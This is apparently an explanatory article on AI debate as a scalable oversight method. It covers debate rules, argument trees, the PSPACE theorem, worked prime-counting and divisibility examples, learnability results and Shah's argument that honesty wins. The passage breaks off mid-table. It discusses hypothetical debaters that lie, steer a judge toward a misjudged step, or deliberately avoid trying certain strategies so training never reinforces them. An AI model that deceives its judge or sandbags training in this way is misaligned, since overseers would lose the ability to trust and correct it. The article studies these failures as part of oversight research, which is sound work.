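# AI debate as a method of oversight, and whether an endless debate can converge on correct answers

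## How AI debate works and what it would mean for it to settle a question

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue over a question, a weaker judge (usually a person) reads the argument and picks a winner, and training rewards the system that won. The hope is that the best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI, and most later research starts from their version.

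AI debate is meant to address a weakness of human feedback. Developers train AI models partly by having people rate the models' outputs and rewarding those that score well, which works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the difficulty to hiring a physicist. A client who pays the physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy and incorrect answers, and lay ratings would give an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics the same incentive. Researchers call methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge the work of a more capable AI system scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that the supervisor should need far fewer resources than the system, and that the method must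 work reliably even when the supervisor could not redo the reasoning.

Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering increasingly hard tasks. A person can demonstrate some of them. A person cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can judge the result. For still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, and a second AI system could help by pointing them out. But its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the criticism of that criticism. Debate lets this exchange continue until the judge has enough information to decide.

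### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: what one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

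The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is mainly a way to train the model. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer because, if training went well, the model has learned to give answers it could defend. Both debaters can be copies of one model, much as Go programs improve by playing against themselves. This keeps the two sides equally strong, so that neither can tell lies simply because its opponent is too weak to refute them.

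Researchers have since varied these rules. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assign one debater a true claim and the other a false one, and give each three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters write simultaneously because earlier work found that a judge may favour whoever speaks second. Each turn is called a statement, and a round consists of one turn from each debater.

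### A debate about a holiday

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. The debaters are Alice and Bob.

| Statement | Where the judge leans if the debate stops here |
|---|---|
| Alice: Alaska. | Alaska, with nothing to compare it to |
| Bob: Bali. | Bali, which sounds warmer |
| Alice: Bali is out, because your passport won't arrive in time. | Alaska |
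| Bob: Expedited passport service takes only two weeks. | Bali |

Every statement after the first reverses the verdict. The judge could have felt sure after the second statement by forgetting about the passport, or after the third by not knowing that an expedited service exists. The debate therefore ends when a debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels able to decide.

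This rule leaves the decision to stop with the debaters, who know most about what could still be said. It works only if the losing debater recognises that it has lost and resigns rather than trying one more reply that might work. Because the number of statements is limited, a debate can also end when the turns run out, even if a good reply remains. If the transcript stops after Bob's line about the passport service, the judge can't tell which happened without knowing whether Alice resigned.

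A debater may not change its answer during the debate, although people arguing in good faith often do. If Alice had used her second turn to say "Wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The rule keeps the debate on one line of argument. Each debater picks the single point it thinks will decide the matter, rather than listing every consideration, such as beaches, February temperatures and prices.

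### Argument trees, leaves and defeaters

Drawing the whole case for an answer as a tree helps show how one line of argument could stand in for all the others. Bob's claim that Bali is the better choice is at the top. It is supported by two subclaims, that Bali is warmer than Alaska and that the traveller can get there. The second subclaim rests on another, that the passport will arrive before the flight. That rests on the facts that the expedited service takes two weeks and the flight leaves in a month.

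A leaf is a subclaim simple enough for the judge to check directly. Here the leaves are the comparison of temperatures, the two weeks (the passport office publishes its waiting times) and the month (the date is on the ticket). Depth is the number of steps from the original claim to a leaf, so the date of the flight is at depth three.

According to Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, the claims directly below a point in such a tree must together imply it, and an argument is flawed if one of those steps fails or one of the answers is plainly wrong. Suppose the ticket shows a flight in ten days. Bob's tree then has one false leaf, and Alice can win by following the branch that leads to it. She argues that the traveller cannot get there because the passport will be late, and that it will be late because the flight leaves in ten days. The judge checks one date and never looks at the rest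 of the tree. The judge skips little in this example, but a tree in which every claim rests on two others has about a million leaves at depth 20, and a debate visits only one of them. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good, and a novice can read the score.

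Depth also measures how many rounds a debate has left. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, each new round takes up one disputed objection from the previous round and reduces the remaining depth by one. Whoever wins the final round wins the whole debate.

A debate can end while the argument is still unfinished. Holland and colleagues describe any oversight protocol as a tree of possible messages, in which a leaf is a completed exchange with the judge's decision attached. A limit on statements guarantees that every debate reaches a leaf, but not that the judge can check the final statement. That second guarantee requires termination, the property that every line of the argument reaches a statement the judge can check after finitely many steps. Whether arguments about hard questions have this property is disputed.

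A defeater is a reply that convinces the judge that the previous argument fails. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* gives the example of a person who asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. One AI system proposes buying a kitten. The other answers that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to the office instead. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The second concedes. Each reply is a defeater only because the judge accepted it when it was made, so a defeater can be either an honest correction or a clever falsehood. The essay assumes that every dishonest argument has an honest defeater, but allows that honest arguments may have dishonest ones.

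### Why honesty might win

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose the holiday debate has only the two opening answers, and the judge can correctly rank any two destinations. If Alice names anything short of the best place, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice should open with the best. Honest play is therefore the equilibrium, and the judge never has to search through all the world's destinations. This result depends on how the judge decides. If the judge preferred whichever place sounded warmer, the same reasoning would lead Alice to open with the warmest-sounding place.

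In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) turn this into a standard for judging debate designs. They assign every answer a number for its distance from the truth, and call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads only to answers at distance zero. The condition has to cover every equilibrium because a game may have both an honest one and a dishonest one, and training could end up in either.

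Irving and colleagues rest the case for debate on one claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. The tree suggests it might be true because a liar has to defend the whole argument, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. But people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a misleading point that takes one sentence to make may take several rounds to explain away. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the claim as something to test for each kind of question and judge. Results so far are mixed. Carro and colleagues, for instance, found that debate made human judges more accurate but did not consistently help weaker AI judges.

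### Three meanings of "converge"

Researchers ask whether debate converges, and they can mean at least three different things by it.

In the most immediate sense, a debate settles a question if the judge's opinion has stopped changing by the end. The 2018 paper lists the possibility that this won't happen among its reasons to worry. The number of statements has to stay reasonably low, and after the final one, further argument should not convince the judge of anything new. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, Irving and colleagues write, "the model is not working." They add that an experimenter can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. The holiday debate would fail this test, because it was cut off after four statements with neither side resigning.

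Kovařík and Carey construct a case of complete failure, in which the debate is over whether a hidden row of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The judge believes that ones are rare, but every digit is a one. Each time a debater reveals another digit, the judge assumes that no more ones remain and switches to the opposite answer with great confidence. A judge who reports being 95% sure of one answer may therefore become 95% sure of the other after a single further statement. A stable opinion can also be wrong, because a judge with a firm false belief may never change their mind.

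Convergence can also mean that the verdict on a question stops changing as the permitted length grows, comparing separate debates of two rounds, four, eight and so on, each played as well as possible. Kovařík and Carey analyse a toy model in which the world is a list of features, each statement truthfully reveals one of them, and the judge hears N statements from each side. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, either debater can reveal everything relevant alone, and the verdict is right. If it depends on N + 1, the error in the worst case can be as large as the scale allows. The verdict on any such question therefore converges as N grows, but a debate one round too short may be entirely wrong, with no gradual improvement beforehand to signal the change.

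In *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) asked other researchers what a judge may infer from a debate of a given length. Christiano answered that if nobody challenges a statement while N + 1 steps remain, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it in a debate of length N. With no steps remaining, the judge can only make a best guess. He called the open research question how much an answer's being defensible at length N proves, and he hoped that the inference grows stronger as N increases.

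The third meaning concerns training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might one day argue that a debate-trained system is safe. The argument requires that the models approach equilibrium during training and that the equilibrium be honest, and neither condition implies the other. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that would prevent the models from approaching equilibrium. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Buhl and colleagues also worry that a model might deliberately avoid trying certain winning strategies, such as a counterargument it would rather people did not know about, so that training never reinforces them.

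### Another method with the same name

Many papers use "debate", or "multi-agent debate", for a procedure with no judge. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a typical version. An odd number of AI agents each answer a question independently. If more than half agree, that answer is the output. Otherwise, every agent reads the others' answers and reasoning and tries again, until a majority forms. If the rounds run out first, the procedure picks one of the remaining answers at random. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* covers debate with and without a judge, and mentions a 2023 study in which copies of a model became more accurate by talking until they converged on an answer.

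The agents' opinions converge there, but theorists disagree about whether they converge on the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two results. Hu and colleagues prove that they do if the discussion starts from a correct seed, while Choi and colleagues argue that we should expect no improvement when identical agents share information equally. Neither result carries over directly to judged debate, where the debaters compete and never have to agree, and where the purpose is to let a weaker party supervise a stronger one.

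### Five views on when a debate settles

Researchers have defended or explored five views on when a judged debate settles. The most optimistic is that a few rounds are enough, because the judge can rely on one line of argument instead of checking the whole tree of possible arguments. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the theorem behind this view, that debate extends the questions a judge can decide to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Rohin Shah, in the discussion below *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, argues that honesty wins if the debate can run long enough for the true argument to reach a point that no dishonest reply can defeat. A third view is that every argument has a convincing reply, in which case a debate can go on for ever without favouring the truth, and whoever spoke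 last wins if it is cut off. Barnes and Christiano raise the possibility that a false argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find in time, which they call the obfuscated argument problem. Work on new protocols, such as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), pursues the idea that better rules for the debaters and the judge can make debates settle in time.

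## The view that a few rounds are enough

The case for short debates comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the time and memory needed to answer a question grow as the question gets longer. If n is the length of a question, a method runs in polynomial time when its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For a question of length 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that tries all 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits needs more than 10³⁰.

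P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where, if the answer is yes, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Suppose a host wants to know whether 100 guests can sit at three tables so that no two who have quarrelled share a table. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign the guests, and no known method is fast for every guest list. But the host can check a proposed seating plan by going through the list of quarrels once. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

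Irving and colleagues compare P to tasks a person can demonstrate, and NP to tasks where a person can only judge the result. They propose debate for questions where a person can do neither.

### Each statement adds a quantifier

The comparison can be made exact by replacing the human judge with a program H that reads the question and the debate and returns yes or no in polynomial time. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. If neither says anything, H has only the question q and can settle the problems in P. If Alice may make one statement, x, the answer is yes when some x makes H return yes. The problems that can be settled this way are those in NP, and the seating plan is an example of x.

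If Bob may reply with a statement y, the answer is yes when there is an x Alice can state such that, for every y, H accepts. The two opening answers in the holiday debate had this form, since Alice won only if the judge ranked her destination at least as high as every rival Bob could name. "There is" and "for every" are called quantifiers, and each further statement adds one.

| Statements | The answer is yes when | Class |
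|---|---|---|
| 0 | H accepts q | P |
| 1 | there is an x such that H accepts | NP |
| 2 | there is an x such that for every y, H accepts | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| n, a fixed number | n alternating quantifiers, then H accepts | n-th level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| a number that grows polynomially with the question | the same, with polynomially many quantifiers | PSPACE |

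These correspondences date from 1976, long before AI debate. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits the result for a fixed number of turns to Stockmeyer and Wrathall, and the result for PSPACE to Chandra and Stockmeyer.

A short debate can cover a very wide tree of arguments because the judge needs to hear only one reply at each turn. If a reply is 100 bits long, a debater has 2¹⁰⁰ to choose from, but a perfect player picks the best one, and if that fails, all the others would too. The number of rounds needed therefore depends only on the tree's depth.

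### The theorem and its proof

Irving and colleagues state a theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

The proof takes two lines. A textbook theorem guarantees that every problem in PSPACE has a formula like the one in the last row of the table, which is true exactly when the answer is yes. The program H in that formula becomes the judge. If the formula is true, Alice can always choose a statement that keeps it true, whatever Bob says. Bob can likewise keep a false formula false.

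The argument rests mostly on the textbook theorem. Course slides from the University of Washington sketch its proof as a game that is already a debate. A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible memory states, so a program that finishes must do so within about 2ᵐ steps, because returning to an earlier state would trap it in an endless loop. Alice claims that the program ends by answering yes, and names the state of the memory halfway through. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice names the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about m rounds they disagree over a single step, and the judge checks whether the program goes from the one state to the next.

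Debates of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who would win by exploring the possible statements one branch at a time, remembering only the current branch.

### Counting primes in ten rounds

There are 172 prime numbers up to 1,024, of which 97 are below 512 and 75 are above. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. The judge doesn't know the true number and doesn't have time to test all 1,024 numbers.

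In the protocol that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to her total. Since the true figures add up to 172, at least one of hers is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice has to split that half the same way, and the disputed range shrinks each time. The table shows one possible debate, with the true figures in brackets.

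| Round | Alice on the lower half | Alice on the upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512: 97 (97) | 513–1,024: 76 (75) | upper |
| 2 | 513–768: 38 (38) | 769–1,024: 38 (37) | upper |
| 3 | 769–896: 19 (19) | 897–1,024: 19 (18) | upper |
| 4 | 897–960: 8 (8) | 961–1,024: 11 (10) | upper |
| 5 | 961–992: 5 (5) | 993–1,024: 6 (5) | upper |
| 6 | 993–1,008: 1 (1) | 1,009–1,024: 5 (4) | upper |
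| 7 | 1,009–1,016: 2 (2) | 1,017–1,024: 3 (2) | upper |
| 8 | 1,017–1,020: 1 (1) | 1,021–1,024: 2 (1) | upper |
| 9 | 1,021–1,022: 1 (1) | 1,023–1,024: 1 (0) | upper |
| 10 | 1,023: 1 (0) | 1,024: 0 (0) | lower |

Alice ends up claiming that 1,023 is prime. It is 3 × 341, so she loses. The judge has done ten additions and tested one number. Alice could have put her error elsewhere, for instance by claiming 98 primes in the first half, but Bob would then have challenged that half. She couldn't remove the error, because if a total is false, at least one of its parts must be false too. If she had given the true total, 172, she could have given true figures at every step, and Bob could not have won.

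When a debate is about how many primes lie in a range, doubling the range adds only one round. Counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds of debate, while the fastest direct method that Irving and colleagues cite would need on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion.

The same halving works for a simulation if each step follows from the previous one by a fixed rule (random simulations need different debate rules). Alice states the outcome after a million steps and the situation after half a million. Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about one step, which the judge can check. A billion steps would take 30 rounds, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Irving and colleagues argue that debaters can treat ordinary arguments the same way, compressing a long chain of reasoning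 by stating what its first half establishes and then choosing which half to examine.

"A few rounds" therefore means few compared with the number of steps in the computation, and may still be many compared with the length of the question. A program with a million bits of memory might run for 2 to the power of a million steps, and halving that down to one step takes a million rounds, which the theorem allows. The practical hope is that easier problems need far fewer rounds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* treats a debate as standard if its depth is at most a constant multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question, so making the question a thousand times longer adds only a modest number of rounds.

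### Rounds, length of transcript and reading time

The work a debate takes depends on the number of rounds, how much the debaters write, and how much of the transcript the judge reads. Designers can often reduce one of these by increasing another.

Suppose a simulation runs for about a million steps, and writing down the situation at any moment takes 1,000 bits. With halving, the debate lasts 20 rounds and Alice writes about 20,000 bits. The debate could instead take a single round if Alice wrote out the situation after every step, about a billion bits in all, and Bob pointed to the first wrong step. Either way, the judge needs to read only Bob's choices and the situations just before and after the disputed step, roughly 2,000 bits. But a billion-bit statement would break any sensible limit on length. Irving and colleagues also want statements to be short because a debater then needs many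 of them to manipulate the judge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study only the judge's reading time, since human time is likely to be the most expensive part of the process. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide every case correctly when the honest debater plays well. This includes bits read from both the question and the transcript, but the transcript's total length doesn't count.

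Their basic technique applies to any computation drawn as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for its output and two inputs. If the simulation above takes ten billion gates, the judge reads about 37 bits instead of 2,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, but other researchers use that term for questioning a copy of the opponent.

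A problem in PSPACE may need a circuit too large for anyone to write out. The debaters therefore hold an ordinary debate first. Alice then writes out the computation the judge would use to reach a verdict from the full transcript, and Bob points to a mistake in it. That computation has polynomial size, so the logarithm of its size is at most a constant multiple of log n. This gives the main theorem, that the problems a judge can decide by reading at most a constant multiple of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the judge an advice string of polynomial length for each length of question.

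The judge can't manage with many fewer readings. With k yes-or-no readings, each chosen based on the earlier results, the judge could read fewer than 2ᵏ different places across all possible results. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, every bit must be among those places, so 2ᵏ must exceed n. Letting the judge flip coins saves at most about three readings.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 readings, however complex the problem. By their own formula, 20 is the minimum for a question of that size, and the number rises with the difficulty of judging, though it stays tiny. The method uses 23 readings if the judge's computation takes a million gates, and 43 if it takes a trillion.

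Proving that any natural problem needs more readings is very hard. If a problem in NP required at least log₂ n + 6 readings, its smallest circuit would need at least 8n gates, because log₂ s + 3 readings are always enough for a problem with a circuit of s gates. Nobody has proved a bound that high for any specific problem in NP. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the record at about 5n. The record is lower for circuits that may use every kind of two-input gate. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cites bounds of 3.1n by Li and Yang and 3.5n by Mishra and Santhanam. By November 2026, a paper listed in the references of *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) had raised this record to roughly 4n. So for a million-bit question, showing that one problem in NP requires 26 readings would be a breakthrough in a field that has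 moved slowly for decades.

A judge who already knows the whole question can read even less of the debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who hears only a few random sound bites of a debate between two candidates, but can still tell who won if the candidates follow the right format. For every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the voter hears stays constant however long the question is. Each candidate must encode every statement so that any two valid statements differ in many places, and after the last statement one candidate adds a proof that the full debate would have convinced the voter. A false claim then shows up in enough places that a random sample has a good chance of catching it. This doesn't conflict with the log₂ n minimum, because Condon and colleagues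 don't count the bits the voter reads from the question. But no person could follow a debate in this encoding, so the result is better evidence about what verification requires in principle than about how to run a debate for people.

One round can also be enough if the judge may question the debaters separately. *Short Quantum Games* describes a game in which the judge sends each debater a message, each replies, and the judge decides. Neither debater sees what the judge asked the other, so a liar can't adjust its answer to fit the other's question. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010), Feige and Kilian showed that this single exchange reaches PSPACE, and that polynomially many exchanges reach EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

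### Judges who can follow only a few statements

A long debate may be more than a person can keep in mind, even when each step is simple. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory this limit doesn't weaken the judge, as long as the length of each statement can grow polynomially with the length of the question, because debaters can repeat whatever matters from earlier statements. In round 8 of the prime-counting debate, for example, the judge needs to know only that Alice has claimed three primes between 1,017 and 1,024 and how she now divides them.

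The condition on the length of statements is essential. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* considers a judge who has a fixed amount of memory, however long the question is, and doesn't flip coins. In an open debate, such a judge can settle only regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. The judge could tell whether a row of digits contains an odd number of ones, but not whether it contains more ones than zeros. People are somewhere between these two models. Irving and colleagues expect that judging through a small window would feel unnatural and might make people more error-prone.

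### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will. They hope that nearly perfect debaters would sometimes miss an argument but would not set out to mislead, and they call this hope "far from a solid argument." In the prime-counting debate, if Bob disputes a true figure even once, Alice can defend it honestly and her original lie survives. If Bob finds the false half 95% of the time in each round, he catches Alice in only about 60% of ten-round debates and 36% of 20-round debates.

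Bob can choose correctly only if he knows how many primes lie in each half, which is the kind of question the judge wanted answered. Irving and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE, and present the theorem as an analogy. It suggests that the models' abilities, rather than the judge's, could limit debate. If the debaters have limited computing power, the tree may contain a lie that neither can find, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

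It also assumes a judge who never misjudges a small step. A low error rate is not enough, because the debaters choose which step the judge sees. In an argument tree with a million leaves, a judge who is wrong about one leaf in a thousand is wrong about a thousand leaves. A dishonest debater who knows the judge well only needs to steer the debate to one of them.

Small steps can also be hard to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729, so she can't retreat to an earlier page when Bob answers, and the dispute eventually narrows to a single inference. The judge may then have to decide whether "the free functor from sets to groups is unique" follows from three other sentences about functors. Someone with basic mathematical training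 could check the logic without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. They suggest that a judge above some level of ability is good enough, and leave it to experiments to find out whether people reach that level. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a similar idea from Irving and Askell, that debate becomes useful only once judges pass a minimum level of capability.

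Much everyday evidence also doesn't combine as simply as counts of prime numbers. Halving works for primes because the counts for the two halves add up to the count for the whole. Irving and colleagues say that debate handles several lines of evidence perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines them, but they don't know whether it works in general. If ten weak clues together make a strong case, refuting one of them proves little. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater has overstated it. Even a plain average can be awkward to check, because a million records take about 20 halvings, and each time the judge has to understand which group of records the debaters mean.

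The case for short debates is strongest where the parts of an argument combine by an explicit rule and the final step has a definite answer, as in computations, formal proofs and board games. If a question is too deep for the permitted number of rounds, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who shows that it is.

### Whether debaters can learn to play this way

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* makes a more basic objection. The theorem describes a game between players who already know what will convince the judge. But debate is a training method, and debaters don't know this when training starts, so training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists.

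The paper also questions whether AI systems will surpass people mainly in computing power. If no physical machine is fundamentally faster than a quantum computer, as is widely hypothesized, even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone those in PSPACE. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. On this account, the list of problems that debate can decide is not very informative until someone shows which of them debaters can learn to answer.

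To study this, the paper models training as a long series of questions. For each question, one debater, the Proposer, gives an answer, and the other, the Responder, argues against it. The judge then announces a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the correct answers. The paper counts the Proposer's wrong answers.

The paper's main positive result concerns debaters who cooperate to find the truth and don't act at random. For each set of possible judges, it defines a debate learning dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that any sequence of questions and verdicts can force on these debaters. If the dimension is finite, the best method makes exactly that many mistakes in the worst case; if it is infinite, no method can keep its mistakes below a fixed limit. The definition doesn't include the problem's complexity class.

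Competing debaters can fail to learn even a trivial problem. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every time, and the Proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge gives the true answer whatever the Responder says if the Proposer uses the decisive argument, but agrees with the Responder if the Proposer uses the weak one. A Proposer that starts at random has a one-in-four chance of choosing both the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder then happens to endorse the wrong answer, the judge accepts it. Because the Proposer has won, it has no reason to change and keeps giving the wrong answer forever.

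A Responder may help its opponent if its objective is to do as well as possible in the worst case. The worst case is a Proposer with an unbeatable argument, against whom the Responder loses every time, so helping scores the same as any other strategy. The paper's remedy is to penalise the Responder only for losing debates that it could have won. With this change, the Responder contradicts the Proposer every time, and the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. But in another example, competing debaters who follow the improved objective can still answer half of all questions wrongly, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

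The paper also finds that a few wrong verdicts can lead to many mistakes. Suppose the same answer is correct for every question, and for each question, one of the four possible exchanges of arguments misleads the judge. Cooperating debaters can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average, because three-quarters of the verdicts are right. But suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the debates. Then only two-thirds of three-quarters of the verdicts are right, which is exactly half, so the debaters can learn nothing from them. More generally, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times the learning dimension. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a correct answer after each question except for k wrong ones, the number of mistakes eventually grows little faster than k.

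The failures occur in examples built to produce them, so they can't be used to estimate how often real training would go wrong. They show that knowing a problem is in PSPACE is not enough to predict whether debate can teach a model to solve it. The paper suggests that developers explore training with cooperating debaters, but those debaters share the aim of finding the right answer, and developers turn to debate because they can't assume their models have that aim.

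## The view that an unlimited debate settles when the true argument comes to an end

The PSPACE theorem assumes a limit on the number of statements in a debate. Rohin Shah asked what happens without that limit, and discussed it with Abram Demski in 2020 and 2021 in the comments on Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Shah held that an honest debater wins if the debate can run long enough and the argument for the truth eventually reaches statements the judge can check.

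### Weak factored cognition

Shah's condition is a version of the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. In the strong version, a person who can't answer a question directly can always think of suitable subquestions and combine the answers. The weak version requires only that a suitable tree exists. For every question with a correct answer, there is an argument tree that meets three conditions:

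- A person can verify the answer at every leaf.
- At every point above the leaves, a person can verify the answer there by assuming that the answers directly below it are correct.
- A person who has correct answers to the subquestions never accepts a wrong answer to the question above them.

Shah added later in the discussion that the hypothesis should probably also require the tree to be finite.

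The difference between the strong and weak versions is like the difference between finding a proof and following one. Iterated amplification, a related training method in which a person does the splitting, depends on the strong version. Debate depends only on the weak version, because the debaters look for the tree and the judge just has to follow it. But the debaters must be capable enough to find the whole tree.

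### Shah's proof

Suppose that Alice speaks first, that the debaters take turns, and that they can go on for as long as they like. Shah's claim is that Alice always wins if she is honest. The proof goes as follows:

1. By weak factored cognition, the correct answer has a finite tree that the judge can verify.
2. Alice gives the correct answer and says that it follows from the answers to the subquestions directly below it.
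3. Bob has to concede or dispute one of those subanswers. Attacking the inference won't help him, because the judge can verify that the subanswers support the answer.
4. If Bob disputes a subanswer, Alice defends it in the same way, using the part of the tree below it.
5. Each challenge brings the debate one step closer to a leaf. The tree is finite, so Bob must either concede or arrive at a leaf.
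6. The judge checks the leaf. Every answer in Alice's tree is correct, so the judge rules for her.

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium strategy for Alice, the first debater, because no other strategy can do better than winning every time. But once Alice has given the correct answer, Bob, the second debater, has no honest way to win, so he may say anything that gives him a chance. Shah doesn't see this as a serious problem, because people can use the first debater's answers and ignore the second's.

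If both debaters answer at the same time, neither has the advantage of claiming the truth first. Shah argues that an honest debater then has at least a 50% chance of winning. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so no strategy can guarantee more than that, and honesty is again an equilibrium strategy. Demski had expected the debaters to vary their answers at random, since two debaters who give the same answer can only draw. He accepted that they would prefer a draw if giving the worse answer meant losing, but he wasn't sure that the worse answer would lose.

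The result doesn't rule out other equilibria in which the debaters lie. Shah thinks honesty is the only equilibrium if every line of argument ends before the debate does, because the honest debater then always reaches a point where no dishonest reply is left. If most arguments end quickly but a few go on forever, honesty is usually the better strategy, but a dishonest one can sometimes do equally well.

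*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a similar guarantee for a protocol of limited length. If the opening claim is correct, breaking down every claim honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy for Alice, meaning that it wins whatever Bob does. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed only that Bob had a winning reply to each dishonest strategy of Alice's, and that reply could depend on her strategy in complicated ways. A dominant strategy should be easier to learn because a debater can play it without predicting its opponent.

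### A debate three levels deep

As an example of how the proof works, suppose Alice claims that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. Her tree of lemmas has three levels, and Bob disputes one lemma at each.

| Level | Alice's lemmas | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a) n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). (b) The product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6. | b |
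| 2 | (a) At least one of the three numbers is even. (b) One of them is a multiple of 3. | b |
| 3 | Divide the first number by 3. (a) If the remainder is 0, the first number is the multiple of 3. (b) If it is 1, the third number is. (c) If it is 2, the second number is. | b |

The judge now only has to check that if the first number leaves a remainder of 1, the second leaves 2 and the third leaves none. This is true, so Alice wins. Bob could have ended the debate sooner by disputing the algebra at level 1 or the even number at level 2, but both of those claims are also true, and he loses at all five leaves of the tree.

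Now suppose Alice opens with the false claim that n³ − n is always divisible by 24. A few examples make this look plausible, since n = 3, 5 and 7 give 24, 120 and 336.

| Level | Alice's lemmas | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a) n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). (b) The product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 24. | b |
| 2 | (a) The product is always a multiple of 3. (b) It is always a multiple of 8. | b |
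| 3 | (a) Two of the three numbers are always even. (b) Of two consecutive even numbers, one is a multiple of 4. | a |

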